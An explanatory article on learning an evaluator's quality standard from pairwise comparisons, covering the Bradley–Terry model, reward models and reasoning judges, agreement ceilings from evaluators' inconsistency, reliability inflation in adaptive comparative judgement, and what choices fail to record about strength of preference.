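# Learning an evaluator's quality standards from pairwise comparisons, and how far they generalise

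## How does a model learn a standard of quality from choices between two things?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone values from the choices they make. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, which record only which of two items an evaluator judged better. The evaluator may be one person, a panel or a whole community. A computer uses these comparisons to fit a preference model, a program that predicts which of two items the same evaluator would choose, including items the evaluator has never seen. Statisticians have worked with comparisons for about a century, in areas including chess, wine tasting, school assessment and font choice. More recently, the method has become a standard part of training chatbots, where the preference model is called a reward model because its output serves as the reward in another model's training.

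Suppose an editor at a literary magazine has 1,000 short stories to judge. She reads 400 of them in 200 pairs and marks the better story in each pair, without writing down criteria or giving grades. She wants a model to rank the other 600 as she would. She is the only evaluator, and the only evidence of her standard is the text of the 400 stories and her 200 marks.

### From choices to scores

The theory starts from the fact that judges change their minds. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens or children's drawings. Each item gives the observer an impression, such as how heavy or how excellent it is, that varies from one occasion to the next. The observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the moment of comparison. An editor who usually finds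 story A much better than story B will therefore pick A nearly every time, but if the two usually strike her as about equal, she may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday.

The share of wins therefore indicates how far apart two items are. In the simplest of Thurstone's five versions, impressions of each item form a bell curve around a typical value, with the same spread for every item. If two stories' typical impressions are one spread apart, the higher one wins about 76% of the time. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct", and the researcher chooses its zero point.

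The formula in general use today is a close relative. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, published it in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Each item has a score, s, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

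The chance that the evaluator picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. The logistic function converts that difference into a chance, following an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% where the scores are equal. Thurstone's bell curve leads to a nearly identical S-shaped curve, and according to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar results on real data.

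Suppose three stories have scores of 1, 0 and −1. The first has a 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, chance of beating the second. The second has the same chance of beating the third, because the gap in scores is also 1. The gap between the first and the third is 2, which gives the first an 88% chance of winning. Expressed as odds, these chances are 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1 and 7.4 to 1 for a gap of 2. The odds for the first story against the third are the product of the odds for the other two pairs, 2.7 times 2.7 before rounding. This multiplication of odds is one of the assumptions from which mathematicians have derived the formula. It also lets the model estimate the odds for a pair that the editor never compared.

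Adding 5 to every score gives the stories 6, 5 and 4. The gaps are still 1, 1 and 2, so the predicted chances stay the same and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of scores. Analysts choose one set by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). A score of 6 therefore means only that a story ranks above one with a score of 5, not that it is good. Doubling the original scores to 2, 0 and −2, however, raises the predicted chances to 88% and 98%, which describes an editor who wavers much less.

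A hundred stories make 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability that one story is chosen over the other. The Bradley–Terry model replaces those 4,950 probabilities with 99 numbers, one score per story minus one that is fixed by convention. This reduction assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices.

### From a fixed list to stories nobody has compared

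Giving each item a single score works well when the list of items is fixed and there are many comparisons, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a ranking of 130 chatbots there, based on more than 1.7 million votes, in which the average chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons.

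The editor's comparisons fall far short of that. Each of her 400 stories appeared only once, so if she preferred A to B, any scores that put A far above B will fit the data, and no comparison connects either story to the others. The 600 unread stories have no scores. Training data for chatbots usually has the same structure. Sun and colleagues point out that N answers typically come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

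A model can score items that have never been compared if it computes the score from their content. Sports analysts similarly guess the strength of a team that has not yet played by looking at its squad and budget. In 1973 the statistician Springall modelled the score as a weighted sum of measured features. Today the score usually comes from a neural network, which takes in the whole text and returns one number. Because the same network scores every story, what it learns from one pair changes the scores of all the others.

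Training consists of adjusting the network so that the choices the editor actually made come out as probable. The measure of failure, or loss, for each pair is

loss = −log P(observed choice)

If the network gives the editor's choice a 90% chance, the loss is about 0.1. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.3, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

If the editor prefers story A to story B and the network currently gives both a score of 0, the predicted chance of that choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The derivative of the loss shows that the update should raise A's score and lower B's, each in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which here is one half. With a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use, but easy to follow), A moves to 0.5 and B to −0.5. The gap is now 1, the predicted chance of the editor's choice is 73%, and the loss has fallen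 to 0.31. A second update on the same pair would change the scores less, because the model now gives the wrong outcome a probability of only 27%.

A real network cannot change two scores directly. It can only change its weights, which also changes the scores of stories the editor hasn't read. Imagine a network with a single weight, which multiplies some measure of how concrete a story's language is. Story A measures 0.8 and story B 0.3. The weight starts at 0, so both scores are 0. When the editor prefers A, the same update raises the weight by half the difference in concreteness, to 0.25. Story A now scores 0.2 and B scores 0.075. A third story, which the editor has never opened and which measures 0.6, scores 0.15, between the two. The editor may have preferred A for its ending, but she recorded only her choice, and this network has no weight for endings, so the update raises the weight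 on concreteness instead. A large network has millions or billions of weights and can respond to far subtler properties of a text, but the update works the same way.

Sun and colleagues proved that the procedure can work despite sparse data. If the true score varies smoothly with the features the network receives, and training comes close enough to the best possible fit, the predicted chances converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Convergence slows as the number of features grows. The proof also assumes that every item has a true score, so it applies only to evaluators who fit the model, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given editor does.

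The same paper argues that the exact formula matters less than its popularity suggests. Ranking stories or picking the best one requires only scores in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order is acceptable. An ordinary classifier, which learns to label single items as winners or losers, can also produce such an order. Measuring the model's confidence about a particular pair requires the probabilities as well.

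### Why comparisons and not grades

A model could also learn from the editor's marks out of ten, which are simple to train on and appear to carry more information than choices. The researchers who brought human judgments into modern machine learning turned to comparisons mainly because people make comparisons more consistently than they give marks.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which showed the better behaviour. People typically answered in three to five seconds. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made formula for success. The researchers found that it was much easier for people to be consistent when comparing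 clips than when grading them. To check whether comparisons lose anything, they also replaced the human with a computer that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, a model fitted to comparisons did much better than one fitted to each clip's true total reward, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of the language model GPT-2. Their early trials with absolute scores went badly because people could not make fine quantitative distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their labellers chose the best of four texts instead of comparing two, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over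 more options. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four. They used 5,000 of these choices to teach a style and 60,000 to teach summarising.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, almost everyone still trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even when the annotators marked their preference on a graded scale. He opens with a case close to the editor's, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. There is no correct answer to which poem is better, and developers use preferences for this kind of question.

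### Scoring models and reasoning judges

The network described so far is a scoring model, which takes one item and outputs a number. A newer kind of preference model, the reasoning judge, is a language model that receives both items together, writes out its reasons, and then picks the better one.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train judges that read a request and two answers, write out their reasoning and give a verdict. A correct verdict received a reward of 1 and a wrong one received 0, so training strengthened reasoning that tended to lead to correct verdicts. The judges learned to list criteria, draft their own reference answer and recheck the two answers against it. None of the 22,000 training pairs came from a human comparison. For everyday requests, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to a garbled version of the request.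 For mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. This training gives a judge a general notion of a better answer, but to learn a particular editor's taste, it would need her choices, either as examples or as further training.

The two designs overlap. Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that reads a single answer, reasons about it in writing and then scores it from 0 to 10.

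Many judges that see both items at once favour whichever comes first, or second, and change their verdict when the order changes. A scoring model scores each item separately, so the order cannot affect it.

### Measuring how well the model has learned

The basic test is how well the model predicts the editor's choices in comparisons kept out of training, known as held-out data. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it picks the editor's choice. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the training pairs would show little, since a large network can memorise 200 answers.

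Pairwise accuracy also depends on how the researcher holds out data. If stories appear in several pairs, a held-out pair may contain two stories that the model has already seen in other pairs, which is an easier test than two new stories. New stories by the same circle of authors are in turn an easier test than stories from another country or decade. A pairwise accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

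Order-consistent accuracy is a stricter measure for judges that see both items. The tester presents each pair in both orders and counts it as correct only if the judge picks the right item both times. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls testing in both orders standard practice. A judge that tosses a coin each time scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on order-consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first item scores about 50% on ordinary accuracy if the order is random, but zero on order-consistent accuracy.

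Published results are easy to misread because they use different measures of accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues report accuracy from a single random order for three of their benchmarks and order-consistent accuracy for two others, including JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model gets 32%, which is somewhat better than guessing even though it is below 50%. Their own 70-billion-parameter judge gets 60%.

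Whether writing out reasons helps a judge seems to depend on whether there is something to check. On 10,200 pairs that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on, Whitehouse and colleagues list a scoring model from DeepSeek at 68.3% and their large reasoning judge at 66.3%. On pairs of answers to mathematics, science or programming questions, where one answer is right and the other wrong, the judge scores 72.9% and the scoring model 66.7%. The two models also differ in size and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of writing out reasons. Other comparisons are compatible with the pattern. *Think Twice* (2025) lists a scoring model that reaches 95.1% on RewardBench, a widely used general test, but only 70.9% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content and resistance to attractive style. Larger reasoning models did better on RM-Bench, but small ones did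 worse than even the weaker scoring models.

In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of varied preferences, a scoring model with 8 billion parameters picked the right answer in 70.0% of pairs. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all the candidates at once, reached 69.8%. When the testers reworded the requests without changing their meaning, the small scoring model kept its ranking 58% of the time, and the large model did so 16% of the time. An editor who wants one stable order for 600 stories may care more about this consistency than about accuracy. Neither kind of model comes close to 100% on human choices, partly because evaluators are inconsistent and no model can match contradictory choices.

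### Whose standard?

The formula is the same wherever the comparisons come from, so it is easy to lose track of what a model has learned. Suppose it gives story A a 73% chance of being chosen over story B. If all the comparisons came from one editor, this means she would waver, choosing B about one time in four. If they came from a hundred editors who judged once each, it may mean that 73 of them firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

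Thurstone treated a group of observers as a separate case from a single observer. He wrote that moving from one to many requires the further assumption that impressions across the group also form a bell curve, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way". Modern accounts often start with the group. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator has a fixed preference, and all the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn.

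In the editor's case, the model learns one person's standard. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to scientists. Learning one person's standard requires data from that person, or at least checking the model against that person's choices.

Most reward models for chatbots learn the average taste of a group, because developers pool the choices of many paid annotators. That average may not match any one annotator's taste. Annotators also work from instructions that can run to many pages, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers instructions and about 100 worked examples, so the labellers were in effect standing in for the researchers. When choosing the best of four summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while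 a researcher and a labeller agreed 46% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A model that matched the labellers perfectly would therefore still have missed part of the researchers' standard.

A community's revealed choices include its members' votes, purchases, clicks and citations. Votes on Chatbot Arena are direct comparisons, though they come from whoever visits the site and depend on what those visitors ask. Citations are less direct evidence of preference. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes citation counts as a "community verdict" and builds its training data by pairing the titles and abstracts of two papers and labelling the one with more citations as the winner. The resulting preference model then serves as a reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. No one was asked which paper in each pair was better. A researcher may cite a paper because its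 method is useful, because it is famous, or in order to disagree with it, and all of these citations are counted as votes for quality.

Each target needs a different kind of held-out data. For the editor, this is her later choices between stories that were not in the training data. For a panel, it is the judgments of members who took no part in the training, and for a field's citations, it is the citation counts of papers published later.

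## How consistent is the evaluator, and what accuracy is possible?

A model's accuracy means little unless we know how often the evaluator would repeat her own choices. If a model trained on the editor's 200 pairs predicts 80% of her choices in new pairs, that is close to the best any model could do if she would repeat only 70% of her choices on another day. But if she would repeat nearly all of them, the model has missed a good part of her standard.

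### Deriving the ceiling

The direct way to measure the editor's consistency is to show her some pairs twice. Assume that she has a fixed underlying preference in each pair, that any single choice matches it with probability q, and that a slip on the first occasion makes a slip on the second neither more nor less likely. Her two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so

chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

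No model can foresee a slip. The best strategy is to predict her underlying preference every time, which is right with probability q, so q is the agreement ceiling. If r is the share of choices she repeats, solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If an editor makes the same choice 80% of the time when she judges a pair again, a model can predict at most about 89% of her choices. This ceiling is higher than her repeat rate because a mistake in either of her two choices can make them disagree, whereas a perfect prediction has to match only one choice that might be mistaken. The estimate is rough unless she judges many pairs twice. If she makes the same choice on 40 pairs out of 50, the margin of error on the 80% is about 11 points either way, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 81% to 95%.

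Researchers sometimes treat the raw agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model can reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, within six points of that bound. The formula gives a limit of about 83%, which would leave the model about 17 points short.

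The true ceiling probably lies between those two figures, because the formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. For example, an editor who is certain about 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest will repeat all of her certain choices and half of the others, or 80% of her choices. A model can also predict at most 80% of them. With a repeat rate of 80%, the ceiling can therefore be as low as 80% or as high as 89%, depending on how much her certainty varies between pairs. The Bradley–Terry model implies some variation, since stories with similar scores are harder to separate. For the three stories with scores of 1, 0 and −1, it implies that two judgments of the same pair agree 67% of the time on average. The formula gives a ceiling of 79% for that rate, while the true ceiling is 78%.

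Doubt often varies more between comparisons than that. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a panel compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could declare a tie. Among the five annotators the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one answer, and when two annotators both chose an answer, they usually chose the same one. Agreement also varied by subject among the experts who compared research reports, from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the HUMAINE data, which record people's choices between chatbots, the accuracy limit is about 66%.

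For a panel, q also depends on how much the members disagree with each other. If 73 of 100 editors firmly prefer story A, a model that doesn't know which editor is judging can be right at most 73% of the time. A model of a single editor is limited only by how often that editor disagrees with herself.

### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test that is close to the editor's situation, because each evaluator was one person judging material that mattered to them. Chatbot users compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, where one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of the users judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy ceiling of 80% for that rate.

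Their consistency depended on how strongly they had felt. They chose an answer again 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their preference model only on strong preferences, where it predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not trained on. That is close to the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences, but according to the formula, accuracy could reach about 85%. Seventy-five pairs give only a rough estimate, and a switch to "about the same" on the second visit would also have counted as a failure to repeat.

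The formula's assumption of independence fails whenever the same influence acts on both occasions. An editor who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent. *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of rating scales and presents two-way choices as a way around it, but the problem could return if a pair is repeated within the hour. An editor who tends to pick the story on the left will tend to pick the same story again if the layout hasn't changed. Both effects raise the repeat rate without making the editor's choices a better guide to her preference, so the formula puts the accuracy ceiling too high. A preference model that is given the order of the stories could also learn the habit of picking the left one, and gain accuracy on held-out pairs without learning anything about the stories.

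Two health surveys suggest how much the order of presentation affects consistency. Members of the public compared descriptions of people in poor health, and one pair appeared twice in the same questionnaire. In *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, a European survey, the chance of choosing the same description again was 78% when the order stayed the same and 73% when it was reversed. A Dutch survey, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, found a smaller difference, 74.1% against 72.7%. Order accounts for only a few points, and most of the inconsistency remains even when the order stays the same.

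The assumption that preferences are fixed can also fail. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose between snacks, and some pairs appeared twice in one session. Across 1,726 such repeats, the further apart the two presentations were, the less likely people were to make the same choice. Slips alone would not produce this effect. Koriat (2013) studied similar changes as a sign that people partly construct their preferences while choosing, although he accepted that many decisions rest on fairly stable ones. When preferences drift, repeats taken minutes apart make the evaluator look more consistent than she will be over a month. A model that uses her latest choices can also predict her next one better than a model of her average taste.

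Some people also remain less consistent than others over time. Hendel's *Paired comparisons intransitivity* measured how often school pupils contradicted themselves in a questionnaire, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The pupils answered again two years later, and their inconsistency scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.34 in one age group and 0.44 in the other. These correlations are moderate, but they are a reason to measure each editor's accuracy ceiling separately instead of using a figure from other people.

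### School exams and the inflated reliability figure

Schools have tested the consistency of panels on a larger scale. In comparative judgement, teachers look at two pieces of pupils' work and pick the better one, and a statistical model much like Bradley–Terry converts the choices into scores. A strict teacher and a lenient one can make the same choice even if they would give very different marks. Alastair Pollitt, who brought the method into British exams, said that the judge's standard "cancels out". Only differences in strictness cancel out, so two teachers who value different things in an essay will still choose differently.

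*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the trial that made the method well known. Twenty-eight judges assessed 357 design portfolios from 17 schools by making about 3,400 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software used earlier results to pair portfolios of similar standing, because close comparisons provide more information than those with a predictable result. After 17 rounds the reliability was 0.95. This statistic estimates the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays.

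Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, suspected that the adaptive pairing was producing part of the result. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) used simulations to show that the reliability statistic could exceed 0.8 even when the judgments were random.

For example, suppose judges compare 16 essays by tossing a coin every time. If each round pairs essays with equal records, then after four rounds one essay has won all its contests, one has lost all of them, and the other 14 lie in between. The top essay has beaten only opponents that were unbeaten when they met, so the statistical model gives it a very high score. Later rounds pair it with other essays near the top and never with the bottom essay, although that comparison could show that the gap between them is not real. Random pairing regularly produces such comparisons.

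Pollitt replied with simulations in which the pieces of work differed widely in quality. Critics answered that he had taken those wide differences from earlier adaptive studies, whose results were the ones in dispute. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes an experiment with real essays. Two groups of examiners judged the same 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. One group used adaptive pairing and the other used random pairing. The adaptive group's reliability was 0.97. To measure how much adaptive pairing had inflated this figure, examiners then compared every essay in a subset with every other, and the corrected figure was 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures.

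Kimbell, whose team developed the adaptive method, accepted the criticism. He reports that the software company found the same problem when it gave one set of International Baccalaureate essays to two teams of judges. The reliability statistic was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at 0.64. Two similar tests in mathematics gave correlations of 0.86 and 0.87. In 2018 the company's researchers proposed keeping a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the scores of paired items and trusting the statistic only after 12 to 15 rounds. The original software had aimed for a gap of 0.67. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and at least 15 rounds should remove the inflation in the reliability statistic, but he still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

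*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. It also found that researchers can use the reliability statistic as a substitute for measuring agreement between judges if they require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. The editor judged 200 pairs and would need 2,000 to give each of her 400 stories ten comparisons.

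The choice of pairs affects a preference model's accuracy as much as it affects reliability. When two items' true scores differ by 0.67, the better item wins about two times in three, so even a model given every true score could predict only about 66% of the choices. With the same judges and essays, a gap of 1.5 raises that limit to 82%.

### Ten researchers judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The evaluators were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. For each question, four researchers read the proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and stated their confidence. Their agreement was very low at first. They then discussed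 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues derived preferences from the scores and checked how often researchers from the other discussion pair shared them. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) also found low agreement on research proposals, 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Baig and colleagues' study, judgments made with strong confidence after discussion matched those of the other pair 68% of the time. Averaging two researchers' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion did more than average out errors.

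For the final benchmark, the two scores also had to differ by at least two points, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. This estimate is uncertain, since other ways of limiting repeated proposals gave between 70% and 82%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Many of the other pairs combine one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second.

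| Judgments included | Estimated agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs, scores at least two points apart | 77% |

The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest scored 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about plus or minus ten points, so the ranking of the models is mostly unreliable. Even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. None of the models had been trained on these researchers' preferences, so the results give little evidence of what a preference model could learn from more of their judgments.

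Baig and colleagues treat 77% as expert human performance. That figure fairly describes how well one researcher predicts another's label, but higher accuracy is possible. If both researchers are equally prone to slips, the formula gives a limit of about 87%, so a model that captured their shared standard could beat the average researcher. Inconsistency among the researchers doesn't explain the models' poor scores. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' judgments backed the label, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time, only slightly more than on the whole benchmark. Some of its errors apparently came from rewarding proposals for answering the question closely, which the researchers had been instructed to ignore. On pairs that answered the same question, it scored 31%, and 47% when the testers hid the question.

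The benchmark's standard is also mostly that of two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels. All the labels come from scores. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so the label compares scores from two separate rounds of marking.

Filtering for confidence and agreement removes mistakes, but it also removes real differences of opinion. An AI model used transcripts of the discussions to classify 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. Resolving these cases brings the labels closer to what the researchers think. In 23%, however, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Those disagreements reflect the researchers'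 standards, and may be what someone choosing between good proposals most needs to know. A model that scored 87% on this benchmark would have learned where confident researchers see a wide gap between proposals, but it could still be useless for choosing between two that both deserve a 4.

### Does comparing change the judgment?

Besides answering the same question inconsistently, people can systematically reverse a preference when the question changes from "which is better?" to "how good is this?". Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one, about $27 against $19, but when each person saw only one, offers were higher for the intact one, about $24 against $20.

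Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on their judgement until they see a second dictionary. They don't need a second dictionary to see that a torn cover is a defect. Comparing items therefore increases the influence of qualities that are hard to judge alone.

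The same could happen with short stories. When the editor reads two stories side by side, she may notice that one has a much richer vocabulary, which she might have missed if she had read it alone. A clumsy ending would bother her either way. A scoring model trained on her pairs learns the weights she uses when comparing, so the score it gives a single story predicts how that story would fare in comparisons, not how she would judge it alone. If subscribers read one story an evening, her separate judgments may be the better guide to what they will enjoy.

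Other items in view can also change a choice. If one of three rectangles is a decoy that is clearly worse than a second, people may choose the second more often. Experimenters produced this effect with the rectangles in a row and reversed it by arranging them in a triangle. Gaudreau and colleagues note that over a longer session, raters may adjust their internal scale to the items they have seen. An editor who has just read 30 weak stories may give the next competent one a higher grade than it would get on another day. A direct comparison avoids some of this, because the editor judges both stories in the same mood and on the same scale.

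These effects make it doubtful that every evaluator has a single standard that doesn't depend on how they are asked. But inconsistent choices alone don't show that an evaluator lacks one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with injuries to a part of the brain involved in valuation, who chose repeatedly between the same artworks, brands and gambles. Their choices varied between occasions but still fitted an order from best to worst, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict for someone with a real scale and a lot of noise. The two teams that ranked the same mathematics work with a correlation above 0.85 must also have been responding to something they shared.

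Hsee's reversals are harder to explain as noise, because repeating the questions would only confirm that the two ways of asking produce different answers. Comparisons can recover only the standard the editor applies when she reads two stories side by side. If she will accept or reject stories one at a time, the held-out test should include some decisions of that kind.

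## What does a choice between two things fail to record?

When the editor compares two stories, the record shows only which one she preferred. It doesn't show how strongly she preferred it. She may have loved one story and dropped the other after a page, or she may have hesitated for ten minutes and could have gone either way. Nor does the record show whether she would have published both stories or neither. It also omits her reasons, which may have been the dialogue in one pair and the ending in the next. And if the magazine runs themed issues and she compares sea stories only with other sea stories, her choices don't show whether she prefers her favourite sea story to her favourite story about exile.

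### Counting the information

A choice between two stories carries at most 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. It carries less if the outcome was predictable. Ten stories can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, and identifying one order takes log2(10!), or about 21.8 bits. Even an editor who makes no mistakes may therefore need at least 22 choices to rank ten stories.

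Slips raise that number. Suppose each choice matches her underlying preference 80% of the time, which is the figure implied for the chatbot users who repeated 68% of their choices three days later. Each choice then carries at most

1 + 0.8 log2(0.8) + 0.2 log2(0.2) ≈ 0.278 bits

Dividing 21.8 by 0.278 gives just over 78, so she needs at least 79 choices. This count assumes that all orders are equally likely at the start, that she is 80% reliable on every pair however close or far apart the stories are, and that her errors are independent. It also assumes that every comparison is as informative as possible, which no real procedure achieves. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) proves how many choices a long list takes under the same kind of independent error. At 80% reliability, its formula gives about 23% more choices than the simple count.

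Ranking the 600 unread stories from scratch would take about 4,700 bits, or nearly 17,000 choices at this reliability. The editor's 200 marks hold at most 56 bits. A model can attempt the ranking only because it starts with the assumption that similar texts deserve similar scores, and because earlier training on a great deal of prose gives it some indication of which similarities matter. These assumptions rule out nearly all the possible orders before the editor makes her first mark, so much of the final ranking comes from them rather than from her.

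### How much better?

Researchers argue most about preference strength, because many think choices do record it. Their standard argument, which goes back to Thurstone, is that the more often one item beats another, the stronger the preference for it must be.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two pairs of chatbot answers as examples. The answers in the first pair differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Evaluators choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs. If they choose it 99% of the time, the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores is 4.6 in each pair, even though correcting the medical advice matters far more.

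The example works because a win rate measures how reliably people can tell which item is better. That reliability tracks the importance of the difference reasonably well when all the pairs are about equally hard to compare, as Thurstone assumed in the simplest version of his model by giving every item the same spread. It stops tracking importance when two items are so alike that people can reliably choose between them on a trivial difference.

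Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets compare each pair only once, so nobody can observe a win rate. This second objection is weaker because a neural network pools evidence from similar pairs, and Sun and colleagues proved that under their assumptions the predicted win rates approach the true ones. But pooling only improves the estimate of how often an answer would win. If people reject the misspelled answer in all of a thousand pairs, the model will learn a large score gap for spelling.

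The paper also proves an impossibility result. Suppose one chatbot gives the better answer to a medical question and another writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem. Their recorded choices are identical, so any method that learns from those choices must recommend the same chatbot to both, and it will be the wrong one for one of them. The proof covers choices between two answers to the same prompt. If the developers had chosen between the two chatbots as wholes, a single choice with nothing else recorded would have shown the difference between them. Whether choices record the trade-off therefore depends partly on what people compare.

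Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five hired labellers the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. The labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs drawn mainly from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and reported that naming a sum took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. They agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

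The most direct test used pairs of imaginary chatbots that differed in their answers to only three prompts. Labellers chose the better answer to each prompt, said how much the improvement was worth to them, and then chose the chatbot they preferred overall. One learning method used only the three choices, and the other used the amounts the labellers gave.

| | Picks the labeller's preferred chatbot, all 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagree |
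|---|---|---|
| Learning from choices | 83% | 33% |
| Learning from stated sums | 90% | 92% |

Choices alone were usually enough here, since the chatbot that wins on more prompts is usually the better one. When strength of preference changed the verdict, the method without that information did worse than chance. The seven-point advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

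They then trained a real language model both ways, with the sums and on choices alone. On held-out pairs, the two versions favoured the labellers' choice about equally often, 51.6% with sums and 51.1% without. Weighting each pair by the sum at stake raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on choices alone did better on pairs that differed in style, 66.7% against 55.6%. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would have shown almost none of these differences, because it gives a spelling correction the same weight as a medical one.

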